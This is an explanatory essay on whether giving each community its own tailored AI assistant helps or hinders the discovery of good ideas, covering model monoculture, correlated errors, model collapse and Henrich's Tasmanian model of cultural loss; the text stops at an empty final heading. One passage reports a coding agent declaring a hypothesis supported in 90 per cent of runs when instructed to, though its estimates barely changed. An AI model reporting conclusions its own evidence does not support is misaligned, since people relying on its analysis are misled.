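# Does giving each community its own AI assistant help or hinder the discovery of good ideas?

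## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. The best-known assistants are general products, so the same model (the trained network that produces the answers) may help a deacon with a sermon and a chemist with a synthesis. Some companies, governments and associations now offer *tailored assistants*, which their makers have trained or instructed to fit one community's values, sources or language. *Fragmentation* means that communities use different assistants. Whether fragmentation helps or hinders the discovery of good ideas is partly a question about AI and partly an older question about how groups of people find ideas.

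Suppose a congregation wants to know how to look after members with dementia, a political movement how to organise tenants, and a research field why a promising drug keeps failing in trials. If all three used the same assistant, the congregation would benefit from whatever the model has learned about medicine or organising, but all three would be exposed to the same mistakes. If each had its own assistant, the congregation's would draw on scripture and sermons, the movement's on past campaigns, and the field's on its journals, and each might suggest something the other two never would. How useful these suggestions are depends a good deal on whether people outside the community hear of them.

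There are three arrangements to compare. In the first, all the communities share one assistant. In the second, each community has its own assistant, but its members still regularly read work by outsiders and hire, marry and argue with them. In the third, each community has its own assistant and is sealed, so almost nothing comes in from outside.

### Assistants that communities already have

Tailored assistants are on the market for most kinds of community. Change Agent, which makes a chatbot for unions, campaigns and non-profits, says in *AI for Changemakers* that it is "dedicated to making Change Agent biased towards a progressive perspective". Conservative social media companies have built Gab AI and Truth Search, according to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*. For Catholics, Magisterium AI gives cited answers from a database of more than 28,000 Church documents.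 Gloo (2025), a technology company that serves churches, announced a free tool that lets church leaders make an assistant from their own sermons. HUMAIN (2025), a company of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, launched an Arabic-first chat app and advertises its fluency in Islamic culture; more than 600 subject experts helped refine the model. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre develop Apertus, a fully open model. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* presents it as a step towards "sovereign AI", and medical researchers have used it as one of the bases for their own models. Communities have also built assistants for themselves. CIP's *Community Model Library*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public input into AI, lists models by Sri Lankan technology journalists, an interfaith group and people returning from long prison terms.

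Communities want their own assistants partly because they are dissatisfied with general ones. Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026) reports that a consortium of four American universities found significant biases and gaps in how AI models deal with religion. The former prisoners, whose group is called the Second Life Project, asked Claude and ChatGPT how somebody on life parole in San Francisco should go about rejoining society, and what to do about a drink-driving charge. By their own account in the *Community Model Library*, both assistants gave the sort of boilerplate that the parole department already hands out. Their own model has a standing instruction to recommend a lawyer before a parole officer. Two test questions don't establish much about general assistants, but the instruction is a good example of something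 a community may know and outsiders may not.

Some community assistants are tailored much more deeply than others. Magisterium AI searches a special library. Change Agent retrains open models and regularly changes the underlying model. CIP's community models use an ordinary model that compares each question with the community's written principles, drafts a reply, checks the draft against the principles and revises it. A platform that Gloo announced in March 2026 lets religious developers build on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, among others. A Lutheran assistant and a secular one could therefore be the same model drawing on different texts, so the number of differently named products is a poor guide to the number of distinct models behind them.

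### Different assistants and separated people

In everyday speech, "fragmentation" covers both how much the assistants differ and how separate their users are. Either can change without the other. *Connectivity* describes the second, and means how often ideas pass from one person or group to another. Groups that work mostly apart but occasionally exchange ideas have *partial connectivity*.

| | Ideas pass regularly between communities | Ideas hardly pass at all |
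|---|---|---|
| Same assistant | One shared assistant | Two hostile states, each running a copy of the same free model |
| Different assistants | Separate assistants with regular exchange | Separate assistants in sealed communities |

The case of the hostile states is possible, however odd it looks, because anyone may download Apertus and run it behind whatever borders they like. Keeping the variables apart is useful because different policies change them. A government moves society down the table by paying for more models, and to the left by making assistants show their users outside sources. Evidence that one of these moves aids discovery doesn't show that the other does.

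Ideas can spread between communities through a shared assistant if its maker trains later versions on what users write. Tailoring an assistant to each community may prevent this. Change Agent promises not to train on clients' data unless a client invites it to, which is a sensible rule for a union in the middle of a dispute. But under that rule, a tactic that one union works out with the assistant's help will reach other unions only if people pass it on.

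Personalisation differs from both variables. A personalised assistant adapts to one individual, through that person's instructions, profile or past conversations, so two members of the same parish may get different answers. Makers often sell tailoring and personalisation together. Gloo, for example, describes its chat service both as something any denomination could build on with its own theology and as a source of answers driven by each user's profile.

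The distinction matters because personalisation may leave little need for assistants tailored to a community. CIP's *Community Models* describes how three communities (the former prisoners, the Sri Lankan journalists and a group of Nigerian influencers) wrote constitutions for their own AI. Members proposed principles and voted on each other's. Software sorted the voters into opinion groups by their voting patterns, and a principle went into the constitution only if it had high support in every group, so that a majority could not overrule a minority. All three communities finished the process, but the same people then made little use of the chatbots. CIP concluded that a person alone with a chatbot can get most of what they want by asking for it, and that shared rules are more useful where no individual controls the system, such as AI tutors across a school district or triage in a hospital.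 Three groups trying out a prototype are a small sample, and they might have kept using a more capable product. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people will use an assistant because it shares their values. Fragmentation may depend more on what schools, churches and ministries install than on what their members would pick.

### What counts as a discovery

Discovery here means that people find an idea, keep it, recognise that it is good, and spread it to others who could use it. A community can do some of these and fail at the rest. The Second Life Project had found the rule about lawyers and parole officers, judged it sound and written it down. CIP thinks a panel of outside experts would probably have missed it. But few people open the chatbot that contains the rule, so it has not spread far.

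Researchers who study culture use a similar definition. In *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, Mesoudi and Thornton give the minimum requirements for a culture that builds on its own achievements: someone changes a behaviour or a product, others pick up the change by social learning, the change improves performance, and the cycle repeats so that improvements accumulate. *Social learning solves the problem of narrow-peaked search landscapes* defines social learning as change in behaviour that comes from observing or interacting with other people or their products. Taking advice from an assistant arguably qualifies, since most of the model's knowledge comes from people's writing.

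It also matters whose discoveries one counts. A congregation that borrows a method of care from a hospital is better off, but the world's stock of ideas is no larger. The stock does grow when an isolated congregation invents a method and tells nobody, but almost no one benefits. The question about fragmentation concerns all the communities together, so both the number of ideas and how widely they spread matter.

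Improved performance is the awkward requirement in Mesoudi and Thornton's list, though it is easy to check for some technical ideas. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* provides a clear example. British and Chinese students designed virtual arrowheads on a computer and tested them over three seasons of thirty hunts each. Every hunt returned a score in calories, and the total determined how much money the player earned. On each hunt, the player could copy the design of one of five demonstrators after seeing how those five had performed. A better arrowhead brings in more calories, so anyone can use the scores to check for improvement.

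No such number exists for most moral ideas. Suppose one community stops hitting its children. The effects take a generation to appear and are hard to separate from the effects of other changes in those years. If the neighbours value obedience and the reformers value trust, they may also disagree about which effects to look at. Art has a milder version of this problem. Mesoudi and Thornton's examples of performance include the sharpness of cutting tools and the attractiveness of art, and *From Beethoven to Beyoncé* discusses the requirement for aesthetic culture, where it is much less obvious what counts as improvement. People whose taste has changed will tend to prefer the new style, and people whose morals have changed will tend to think they have made progress. Popularity is not an adequate substitute measure, since a moral idea can spread because it suits the powerful.

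The difference is one of degree. Dietary advice is technical, but its results are slow and unclear, while a prison that arranges meetings between offenders and victims can at least count reconvictions. Still, a community can usually recognise a neighbour's better vaccine far more easily than its better morality, and this affects what we can expect communities to achieve by exchanging ideas.

### How ideas vary, spread and vanish

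When every household in a village cooks the same lentil soup, the recipes still differ a little. One cook adds lemon and another leaves out the cumin. These differences are called variation. Guests ask for the recipe with lemon and nobody asks for the one without cumin, so after some years the lemon version is common and the other has disappeared. This process is called selection. *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* lists selection as one of four basic sources of cultural change, along with invention, importation from another culture, and drift, which is random change in how common an idea is. Invention and importation add ideas to a culture. Selection and drift make ideas more or less common, and either can remove them entirely. A sealed community no longer imports ideas, so it must invent anything new itself.

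Drift matters here mostly as *random loss*, which happens when an idea disappears by chance or through faulty copying, not because of a flaw in the idea. Suppose one cook in ten knows the lemon recipe, and each young person learns to make soup from one older cook at random. In a hamlet with ten learners, the chance that none of them picks up the recipe is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 per cent. With a hundred learners, the chance of losing the same recipe is about one in 38,000.

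It is hard to tell from outside whether an idea was lost by chance or rejected. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* recounts how anthropologists took traits on which selection might not act at all, such as first names and dog breeds, and compared changes in their popularity with a model of pure chance, or drift. The model fit well enough for them to conclude that drift is an important process, though critics later objected that other processes can produce the same distributions. *You Name It* (Kessler, Maruvka and colleagues, 2012) found that almost entirely non-random forces govern the rise and fall of baby names, even though the overall statistics resemble those of drift. So if an idea dies out in a community with its own assistant, its disappearance alone won't show whether people considered and rejected it or never came across it.

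*Payoff-biased copying* means copying whoever is visibly doing best, as when a gardener sees which neighbour has the largest tomatoes and plants the same variety. Animals do something similar. *Pay-off-biased social learning underlies the diffusion of novel extractive foraging traditions* says that guppies choose the food patches with higher returns and that capuchin monkeys attend more to the most efficient tool users. It adds that the signs of success can be noisy and that different individuals may need different techniques. The gardener's neighbour, for example, may have larger tomatoes because of better soil rather than a better variety.

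Copying successful options also reduces variety. *Maintenance of prior behaviour can enhance cultural selection* describes simulations of groups of 10 to 200 agents, with 10,000 runs for each combination of settings, in which any agent could copy any other. The more strongly agents favoured high payoffs when copying, the faster and more completely they converged on a few options. The smallest groups converged most, though not necessarily on the best options. The groups were not divided and had no outside source of advice, so this result about small groups doesn't show what would happen in divided ones.

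Whether lost variety does any harm depends on the problem. Suppose a cook improves a kitchen by moving one thing at a time and keeping each change that helps. Eventually every single move makes the kitchen worse, and the cook stops. Swapping the sink and the stove and rearranging everything else around them might produce a far better kitchen, but getting there one move at a time would mean going through several worse ones. Researchers picture such a problem as a *rugged landscape*, a map where each spot is a possible solution and the height of the ground is its quality. The landscape has many hills, and a walker who only goes uphill will probably finish on a low one. If there were only one hill, it would hardly matter that everyone copied the same leader, but with many hills, a whole population can follow its leader to the top of a mediocre one and stay there.

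The hope for fragmentation is that communities with different assistants might start from different ideas and together explore more possibilities. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, expect something similar of diverse teams of AI agents. The fear is that some communities will use their assistants to screen out anything that might change their members' minds, so effectively that they stay permanently closed to outside ideas.

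## How different separate AI models are

Giving every community its own assistant might not produce many points of view. Some of the assistants might be the same model under different names, and even models from different companies may give much the same advice. The variety that separate assistants would add depends on how different their models are, which is harder to measure than it sounds.

### Counting models

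The number of models on the market is misleading when nearly everyone uses one of them. Ecologists have the same trouble with species, since a wood with a thousand oaks and one birch has two species but hardly any variety. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, borrow the ecologists' formula for AI:

D = exp(−Σ w ln w)

Here w is one model's share of use, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ sums over all the models. D, the *effective number of models*, is the number of equally used, fully distinct models that would give the observed diversity. Four models with a quarter of the users each count as exactly four. If the shares are instead 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent, the large model contributes about 0.25 to the sum and each small one about 0.23. The total is 0.94, so D is exp(0.94), or about 2.6. If the large model's share grew to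 97 per cent and the others fell to 1 per cent each, D would be only 1.2.

Even 2.6 is too high if the models resemble each other, because the formula assumes they are distinct. One way models can resemble each other is by tending to make the same mistakes. Statisticians account for this with a second formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of equally weighted opinions and r is the correlation between their errors. If r is 0, every opinion counts in full, and if r is 1, all of them together count as one. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different small models that made rough numerical estimates. At that level, four equally used models count as 1.4 and thirty answers count as 1.65. Adding more models would never bring the total above 1.7, because the formula cannot exceed 1/r. *Detecting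 Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for five models that classified software, whose combined answers were worth about 1.6 independent ones.

The first formula measures how evenly people spread across the models, and the second measures how much another opinion adds. A country could score well on one and badly on the other, so an audit of model diversity would need both.

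### Answers to open questions

Much of what people ask an assistant has no single right answer. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and collected 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail. To compare answers, they turned each one into an *embedding*, a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, answers from different models to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

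Some of the overlap was word for word. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, both used the phrase "sleek, without compromising" when describing a range of phone cases. In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, and the answers fell into two clusters, one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. If the models' advice about dementia or tenants is as similar as their metaphors about time, giving each community a different company's model would add very little variety.

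Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, think the original study's baseline of answers to unrelated requests was too easy. Such answers share no topic, vocabulary or format, so almost any two answers to the same request look alike in comparison. Their stricter baseline is pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically have a similarity score of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them exceed 0.8, the original study's threshold for convergence. Part of the effect remained, since ordinary pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

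Schaeffer and colleagues also recorded the comparisons for time in 750 new answers from 15 models. The river appeared in 80.5 per cent of them. The rest were scattered over 36 other comparisons, including a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher, with no second cluster. The effective number of comparisons, calculated with the same formula as the effective number of models, was 6.2. Much of that variety came from answers that offered several metaphors, which five of the 15 models tended to give. Among answers that offered only one metaphor, the effective number was 1.9.

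I expect this pattern to matter for discovery because it means the models contain uncommon ideas that someone who asks once and takes the first answer will seldom see.

Changing the prompt's wording helps a little. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 to about 35 per cent across twelve topics, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise.

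Their study doesn't show whether people's answers would be more varied. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and a group of people might mostly write about rivers too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) supplies part of the missing comparison, using other metaphor tasks. Native and non-native speakers of English wrote metaphors, some alone and some with help from AI. The researchers then wrote a profile of each participant, with details such as age, education and first language, and had three models do the same tasks in the participants' place. Every simulated pool of metaphors was less varied than every human pool, including the pools from people who had taken ideas from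 an AI. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75.3 per cent of the diversity of people working alone. Variety rose when the simulated non-native speakers composed in their own languages first, but it stayed below the human level. More randomness also helped up to a point, but at the highest setting one word in seven from GPT-4o mini was gibberish.

Each simulated pool came from a single model, so the experiment applies most directly to assistants made by giving one model different instructions for each community. One model given a hundred community profiles will probably produce less variety than a hundred people from those communities. The experiment did not test how varied a pool from many different models would be.

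### Mistakes in common

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Under the formula for correlated errors, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.1.

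The contrast between the models and humans is probably overstated. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 or 0, so when something unlikely happens, all sensible forecasters err in the same direction, even if they worked independently. The human range also comes from earlier research, not from these 568 questions, and all three models are now old. Still, consulting all three would not have provided three separate opinions.

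Exams avoid the problem of unlucky outcomes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models got 84.3 per cent of the questions right, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Yet at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. Even so, fifteen communities with one model each would have held nearly all the right answers between them, but they would have needed a better way than voting to identify them.

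AI models vary in how similar their errors are. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the error patterns of Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, while eight other models had an average correlation of 0.90 with each other. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that grade other models' answers. In one set of graders, the errors of different models had an average correlation of 0.24. Two graders trained from the same base model by the same method, with only the random starting point changed, had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39. Adding the second one raised the effective number of graders by only 0.11.

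One reason the figures vary so much is that researchers disagree about how much agreement to expect from independent models. Two students who have never met will both get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong, without either copying the other. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, applied this idea to 72 models and 14,042 exam questions. (*Monoculture* means that many people rely on the same model, or on models that make the same errors.) After they adjusted for each question's difficulty, the excess agreement shrank a great deal, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

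In their second experiment, Jo and colleagues had to infer how difficult each question was from how many models failed it, because nobody knows in advance what an AI will find hard. A blind spot common to all the models then looks like a hard question, so monoculture is hardest to detect when it is most complete. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed unrelated, and the correlation appeared only after they added other companies' models.

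The reason two assistants fail on the same questions matters little to a congregation that wants a second opinion, but it matters a lot to a government considering paying for a new model. A model with a different background might answer correctly where the others fail, but it won't help much with a question that is simply hard.

### Values, and how deep tailoring goes

Discovering good moral ideas requires assistants that differ in values as well as knowledge. Here too, the evidence mostly points to similarity. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports nearly uniform values across ten leading models, while the values of 47 people who took the same tests varied substantially. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), ten Chinese and ten American models took two surveys of moral and social values. All twenty answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, and asking in Chinese or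 assigning a Chinese persona made only a slight difference.

The evidence on politics is more mixed. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found that Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT differ in their political and geopolitical leanings. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites many studies in which models cluster on the libertarian left, but also research that finds Chinese models more favourable to centralised government and Western ones to liberal democracy. These results can all be true, because models might have similar views on family or honesty and still differ on questions where their makers or governments have a stake.

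Makers of tailored assistants might reply that they choose their assistants' values deliberately. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Alignment*, tested the simplest form of tailoring, an instruction to answer as a member of a given culture. They gave 223 questions from the World Values Survey to groups of five agents, one each for Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand. An agent's *alignment* was how close its answers were to the most common answers in its country. A group's *diversity* was the average distance between two agents' answers, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

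The most common answers in the five countries have a diversity of 44.07. When one model ran all five agents, the highest score among the 18 models was 36.12, from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the measured diversity was chance variation, so the underlying diversity was probably lower. Across the 18 models, diversity and alignment had a correlation of −0.12, which is too weak to show a relationship in so small a sample. Grok 3's five agents, for example, came fairly close to their countries' answers but also stayed close to each other. This can happen because an agent whose answers drift towards the world average may still be near its own country's. A denomination that tests its assistant against its own teaching therefore learns very little about whether its neighbours' assistants differ.

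Xu and colleagues also tried every way of assigning the 18 models to the five cultures, about 1.89 million combinations. The most diverse mixture, which used several companies' models, beat the best single model by only 1.65 points, closing about a fifth of the gap.

Retraining should change a model more deeply than an instruction does. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trained a small base model on about a thousand examples of helpful answers, which included one metaphor for each of several topics. A single example made a metaphor much more common if the model already tended to use it, but had little effect if the metaphor was strange. After one example that compared time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river in 48 per cent of its answers. It started using a strange metaphor about time only after five to seven repetitions.

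The experiment used a small model and tested only metaphors, but it suggests that when a community retrains an open model on its own texts, the model will learn the community's familiar ideas easily but need a lot of repetition to learn its unusual ones, which outsiders are least likely to have heard. In a related test, *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) found that training models to play particular personas made the simulated population less varied. An assistant that looks things up in a library, like Magisterium AI, has an advantage because it can quote an unusual idea without having learned it.

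### Variety of method

The evidence that AI models are similar is weaker for research that involves many steps and choices. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two AI agents, Claude Code and Codex, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Seventy-three teams of human researchers had already studied this question with the same data. Each agent did the whole analysis 20 times with no memory of earlier attempts.

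Codex varied its methods about as much as the human teams did. Claude Code ran an average of 53 different statistical models per attempt, nearly three times as many as Codex. Codex used ordinary linear regression in 95 per cent of its attempts and never used logistic regression, a method for yes-or-no outcomes, whereas Claude Code used each in 70 per cent. None of the agents' statistical models exactly matched a human one, but their estimates were broadly in line with the human ones, so the methods varied more than the results.

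Some of this variety does not require fragmentation, because it came from running one product 20 times. Instructions can also easily produce less useful differences. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, it declared the hypothesis supported in 90 per cent of attempts, up from 10 per cent, while its estimates barely changed. Two communities whose assistants had opposite instructions could therefore reach opposite conclusions without either having tried anything new.

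Similar wording can also hide different ideas. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied programs submitted to data-science contests between 2019 and 2026. AI made the code more alike on the surface but not necessarily in its approach to the problem. Metaphors about time, where the wording is most of the idea, may therefore be a poor guide to what assistants do for an engineer or a research field.

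### When models learn from each other's output

Existing studies compare models at a single point in time. Over time, models may grow more alike because the text they produce goes onto the internet and into later models' training data, unless feedback from different groups of users makes them diverge. *Model collapse* is the decline in a model's quality when its makers repeatedly retrain it on its own output. A model seldom produces the rare things it has learned, so some of them are missing from the next round's training text, and a model trained only on its own output can't relearn them.

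*Knowledge collapse* is the corresponding decline in what people know, towards a narrow and possibly inaccurate set of ideas. It can happen even if nobody publishes machine-written text. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes the article unaided. The model still chose the films, but software that detects AI writing would not catch this.

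*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) describes another way knowledge can collapse, from an economic model by Acemoglu and colleagues. A doctor who works through a difficult diagnosis helps the patient and also adds a little to medical knowledge. If an AI supplies the diagnosis, the patient may do just as well, but the doctor makes less effort and that addition is lost. Eventually the AI's advice gets worse too, because it draws on the same stock of knowledge. Collapse is unlikely if professional norms or curiosity keep doctors working things out.

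Hodel and West asked whether several different models would resist collapse better than one. They ran the following experiment with small models from two families, OPT and GPT-2:

1. They took a fixed amount of Wikipedia text, about 800,000 words and word fragments, and split it at random into 1, 2, 4 or 16 equal parts.
2. They trained a separate copy of the same model on each part.
3. Each model wrote continuations of passages from its own part.
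4. They pooled all the continuations, shuffled them and dealt them out equally as training text for the next round.

They repeated the cycle for ten rounds, each time measuring every model's *perplexity* on real Wikipedia text it had not seen. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. A score of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. A group's score was the average over its models.

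At first, a single model trained on all the text did best, since each of 16 models had only a sixteenth as much to learn from. But the single model deteriorated quickly, and it had the best average score only over the first three rounds with OPT and the first two with GPT-2. Over all ten rounds, a group of four models did best in both families. The group of 16 began badly but improved, and when Hodel and West extended the OPT experiment to 20 rounds, the optimal number of models kept rising. With a larger version of OPT, 16 models were already best over ten rounds. Replacing a tenth of the machine-written text with original Wikipedia text in each round reduced the differences but didn't change the pattern.

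Hodel and West's explanation is that a model learns almost nothing from its own output, and gets worse if it trains on too much of it, whereas another model's output may contain things the first has lost or never knew. Further tests fit this explanation. An OPT model paired with a GPT-2 model did better than two copies of either, and extra copies trained on the same text did not prevent collapse, so the benefit came from differences between the models, not just from their number.

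These models differ greatly from real assistants. The main ones had about 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while today's leading assistants probably have trillions. They were also trained on random portions of Wikipedia, which are much more alike in subject and style than a Catholic library and a union's campaign records. Real communities' models might therefore produce text that is more useful for training each other, or text that is of little use to outsiders. In one variation closer to real communities, Hodel and West trained two models on two different collections of text and tested each on its own collection. The pair did better than a single combined model from the first round.

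Perplexity on a fixed set of old articles also measures only how well the models preserve what people had already written, which is one part of discovery. A model that came up with a better treatment for dementia would not score any better for it, and the experiment has no equivalent of people picking out the good ideas and discarding the rest.

The result also depends on the models exchanging text. Because Hodel and West pooled and redistributed everything after each round, each model got about three quarters of its new text from other models in the group of four, and nearly all of it in the group of 16. Few real communities take in so much from outside. The experiment therefore supports separate assistants only for communities that exchange ideas constantly. The closest test of an isolated community was a side experiment in which a single OPT model started with less text and then trained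 only on its own output. It scored about the same as the single model that had started with all the text, so starting with a smaller share did not protect it from collapse.

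## Why small communities lose ideas

Sealed communities of people can also lose what they once knew. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, explains such losses with a model in which most copies are worse than the original and a small community has fewer outstanding people to copy.

### Copying the best netmaker

Suppose everyone in a village makes fishing nets, and each person's skill is a number. Every newcomer tries to copy the best netmaker. The most common result falls short of the best by an amount α (alpha), but results vary, and β (beta) measures how widely. A few newcomers, through luck or experiment, end up better than the person they copied. Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. From one generation to the next, the average skill then changes by

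−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of people who learn from each other.

The formula is the best person's lead over the average minus the average newcomer's shortfall. The best of N people is ahead of the average by β ln N, which grows with N because a larger group is more likely to contain someone exceptional. If newcomers copied that person perfectly, the average would rise by β ln N. But the most common copy is worse than the best person by α. The long tail makes the average copy better than the most common one by 0.577β (0.577 is Euler's constant, rounded), so the average newcomer falls short by α − 0.577β.

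Skill holds steady when the lead equals the shortfall, which happens when N is e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is 7 and β is 1, the break-even size is about 616. A community of 1,000 then gains about half a point of skill per generation, but if the same people live in five sealed communities of 200, each community loses about 1.1 points.

| α/β | Break-even size | Change per generation with 200 people (β = 1) | Change with 1,000 people |
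|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (easier skill) | 83 | +0.9 | +2.5 |
| 7 | 616 | −1.1 | +0.5 |
| 9 (harder skill) | 4,550 | −3.1 | −1.5 |

A community of 200 people can therefore get better at easy skills while losing harder ones. The decline eventually stops because people settle for a simpler net that they can copy well enough.

Variety in people's mistakes helps the community. Nobody improves on the original net if all the newcomers misunderstand the netmaker in the same way, but if they misunderstand in many different ways, one of them may accidentally make a better net, which the next generation will copy.

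N may also be much larger than the population of one village. Five communities of 200 count as about 1,000 people if their members meet often enough to learn from each other's best netmakers. The model therefore gives a reason to worry about isolated communities, but not about the mere fact that they use different assistants.

### Losses by chance

Small communities are also more likely to lose ideas at random, like the hamlet that had a 35 per cent chance of losing its lemon soup. In *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword*, Ben-Oren, Kolodny and Creanza (2023) simulated groups that invent tools and sometimes forget them. Once the totals had levelled off, a group of 1,000 knew between 2,766 and 2,964 tools, a group of 100 knew between 306 and 395, and a group of ten knew between 0 and 12. *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* points out that a small society also has fewer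 inventors, so small isolated groups are slower to replace what they lose.

Henrich thinks random loss can't explain why a useful skill stays lost for thousands of years, because somebody would reinvent it and others would take it up. In the copying model, people may reinvent a difficult tool many times, but each generation then copies it a little worse than the last, until it disappears again. Copying errors also affect the hardest skills first, which random loss has no particular tendency to do.

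### The Tasmanian dispute

Henrich built the model to explain the history of Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and the rising sea cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, there were about 4,000 Tasmanians. Henrich leaves out children and the old, assumes that men and women learned different crafts, and estimates N at about 800.

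The Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Across the strait, Aboriginal Australians had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, fishing spears and sewn bark canoes. At a site called Rocky Cape, the remains from 7,000 years ago include one bone tool for every three stone ones. By 4,000 years ago the ratio was one to fifteen, and soon afterwards bone tools disappeared from the record, at about the same time as fish bones. Stone tools slowly improved. The model predicts this pattern for a community whose N has fallen, if stone tools were easier to copy than bone ones.

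Henrich disputes some archaeologists' suggestion that the Tasmanians simply gave up things that didn't suit a cold coast. He points to the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, who lived on much the same foods in a harsher climate but used bows, nets, bone tools and several kinds of barbed spear. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in touch with larger groups to the north. By contrast, the Tiwi, who lived on two islands off northern Australia and had little contact with the mainland, tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest food-getting tools in a comparison of 23 foraging peoples.

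Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) reject this reading of the record in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They argue that bone points are the only thing Tasmanians certainly stopped making, and that these are easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end against something rough. Long afterwards, Tasmanians still wove baskets, built waterproof shelters, mined ochre and learned a large repertoire of songs and dances. Losing an easy skill while keeping harder ones is not what the model predicts. The two sides also disagree about the canoes, which Henrich describes as crude rafts and Vaesen and colleagues describe as seaworthy.

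The evidence for fishing is also in doubt, because the fish bones may have come from the guts of butchered seals, although Henrich replies that seal bones continue in the record after fish bones stop. His best remaining point is that some of the bone tools were probably used to make warm clothing, which is harder to make than the tools themselves. Clothing seldom survives, so the Tasmanian evidence can't settle the matter.

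There are similar accounts from other islands. In the early twentieth century, the people of the Torres Islands, in what is now Vanuatu, had only flimsy bamboo catamarans, though their ancestors must have arrived in something better. Their neighbours in the Banks Islands forgot how to build canoes and later began to recover the skill. Henrich takes both cases from a 1912 essay and acknowledges that its evidence is too thin to favour any particular model.

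### Whom people copy

The model assumes that every newcomer can find the best netmaker and copies nobody else. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, examined a later version by Powell and colleagues, in which newcomers learn from a parent first and may then learn from somebody more skilled. When newcomers chose this second teacher at random, group size made almost no difference unless the group was very small. When they preferred the most common skill level, group size made no difference. Even when they favoured the most skilled teachers, a group of 1,000 could sustain hardly more skill than a group of 250. If this version is closer to the truth, dividing 1,000 people into five communities would do far less harm than the worked example suggests.

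The shape of the skill distribution matters less. When Vaesen replaced the Gumbel distribution in Henrich's model with a normal distribution, small communities still lost skill, though the effect was somewhat weaker.

Vaesen and colleagues cite several studies of small societies in which children learn mainly from their parents. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that people learn the basics at home and later improve by copying experts. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, say that they learned most skills from a parent, but young men learn elephant hunting from great elephant hunters. Even occasional copying of experts is enough for Henrich's argument. If newcomers sometimes copy the best person and otherwise copy a parent, skill changes more slowly, but the break-even population size stays the same.

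A larger community is better at improving ideas only if people can tell who is most skilled. *A cultural evolutionary theory that explains both gradual and punctuated change* likewise links faster progress to larger groups where skill or performance is easy to see. This is a serious limit for moral ideas, which are harder to judge than fishing nets. If people settle moral questions by following their parents or the majority, a large community will have little advantage in improving its morals, though it is still less likely to forget a moral idea by accident.

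### Tools, knots and paper planes

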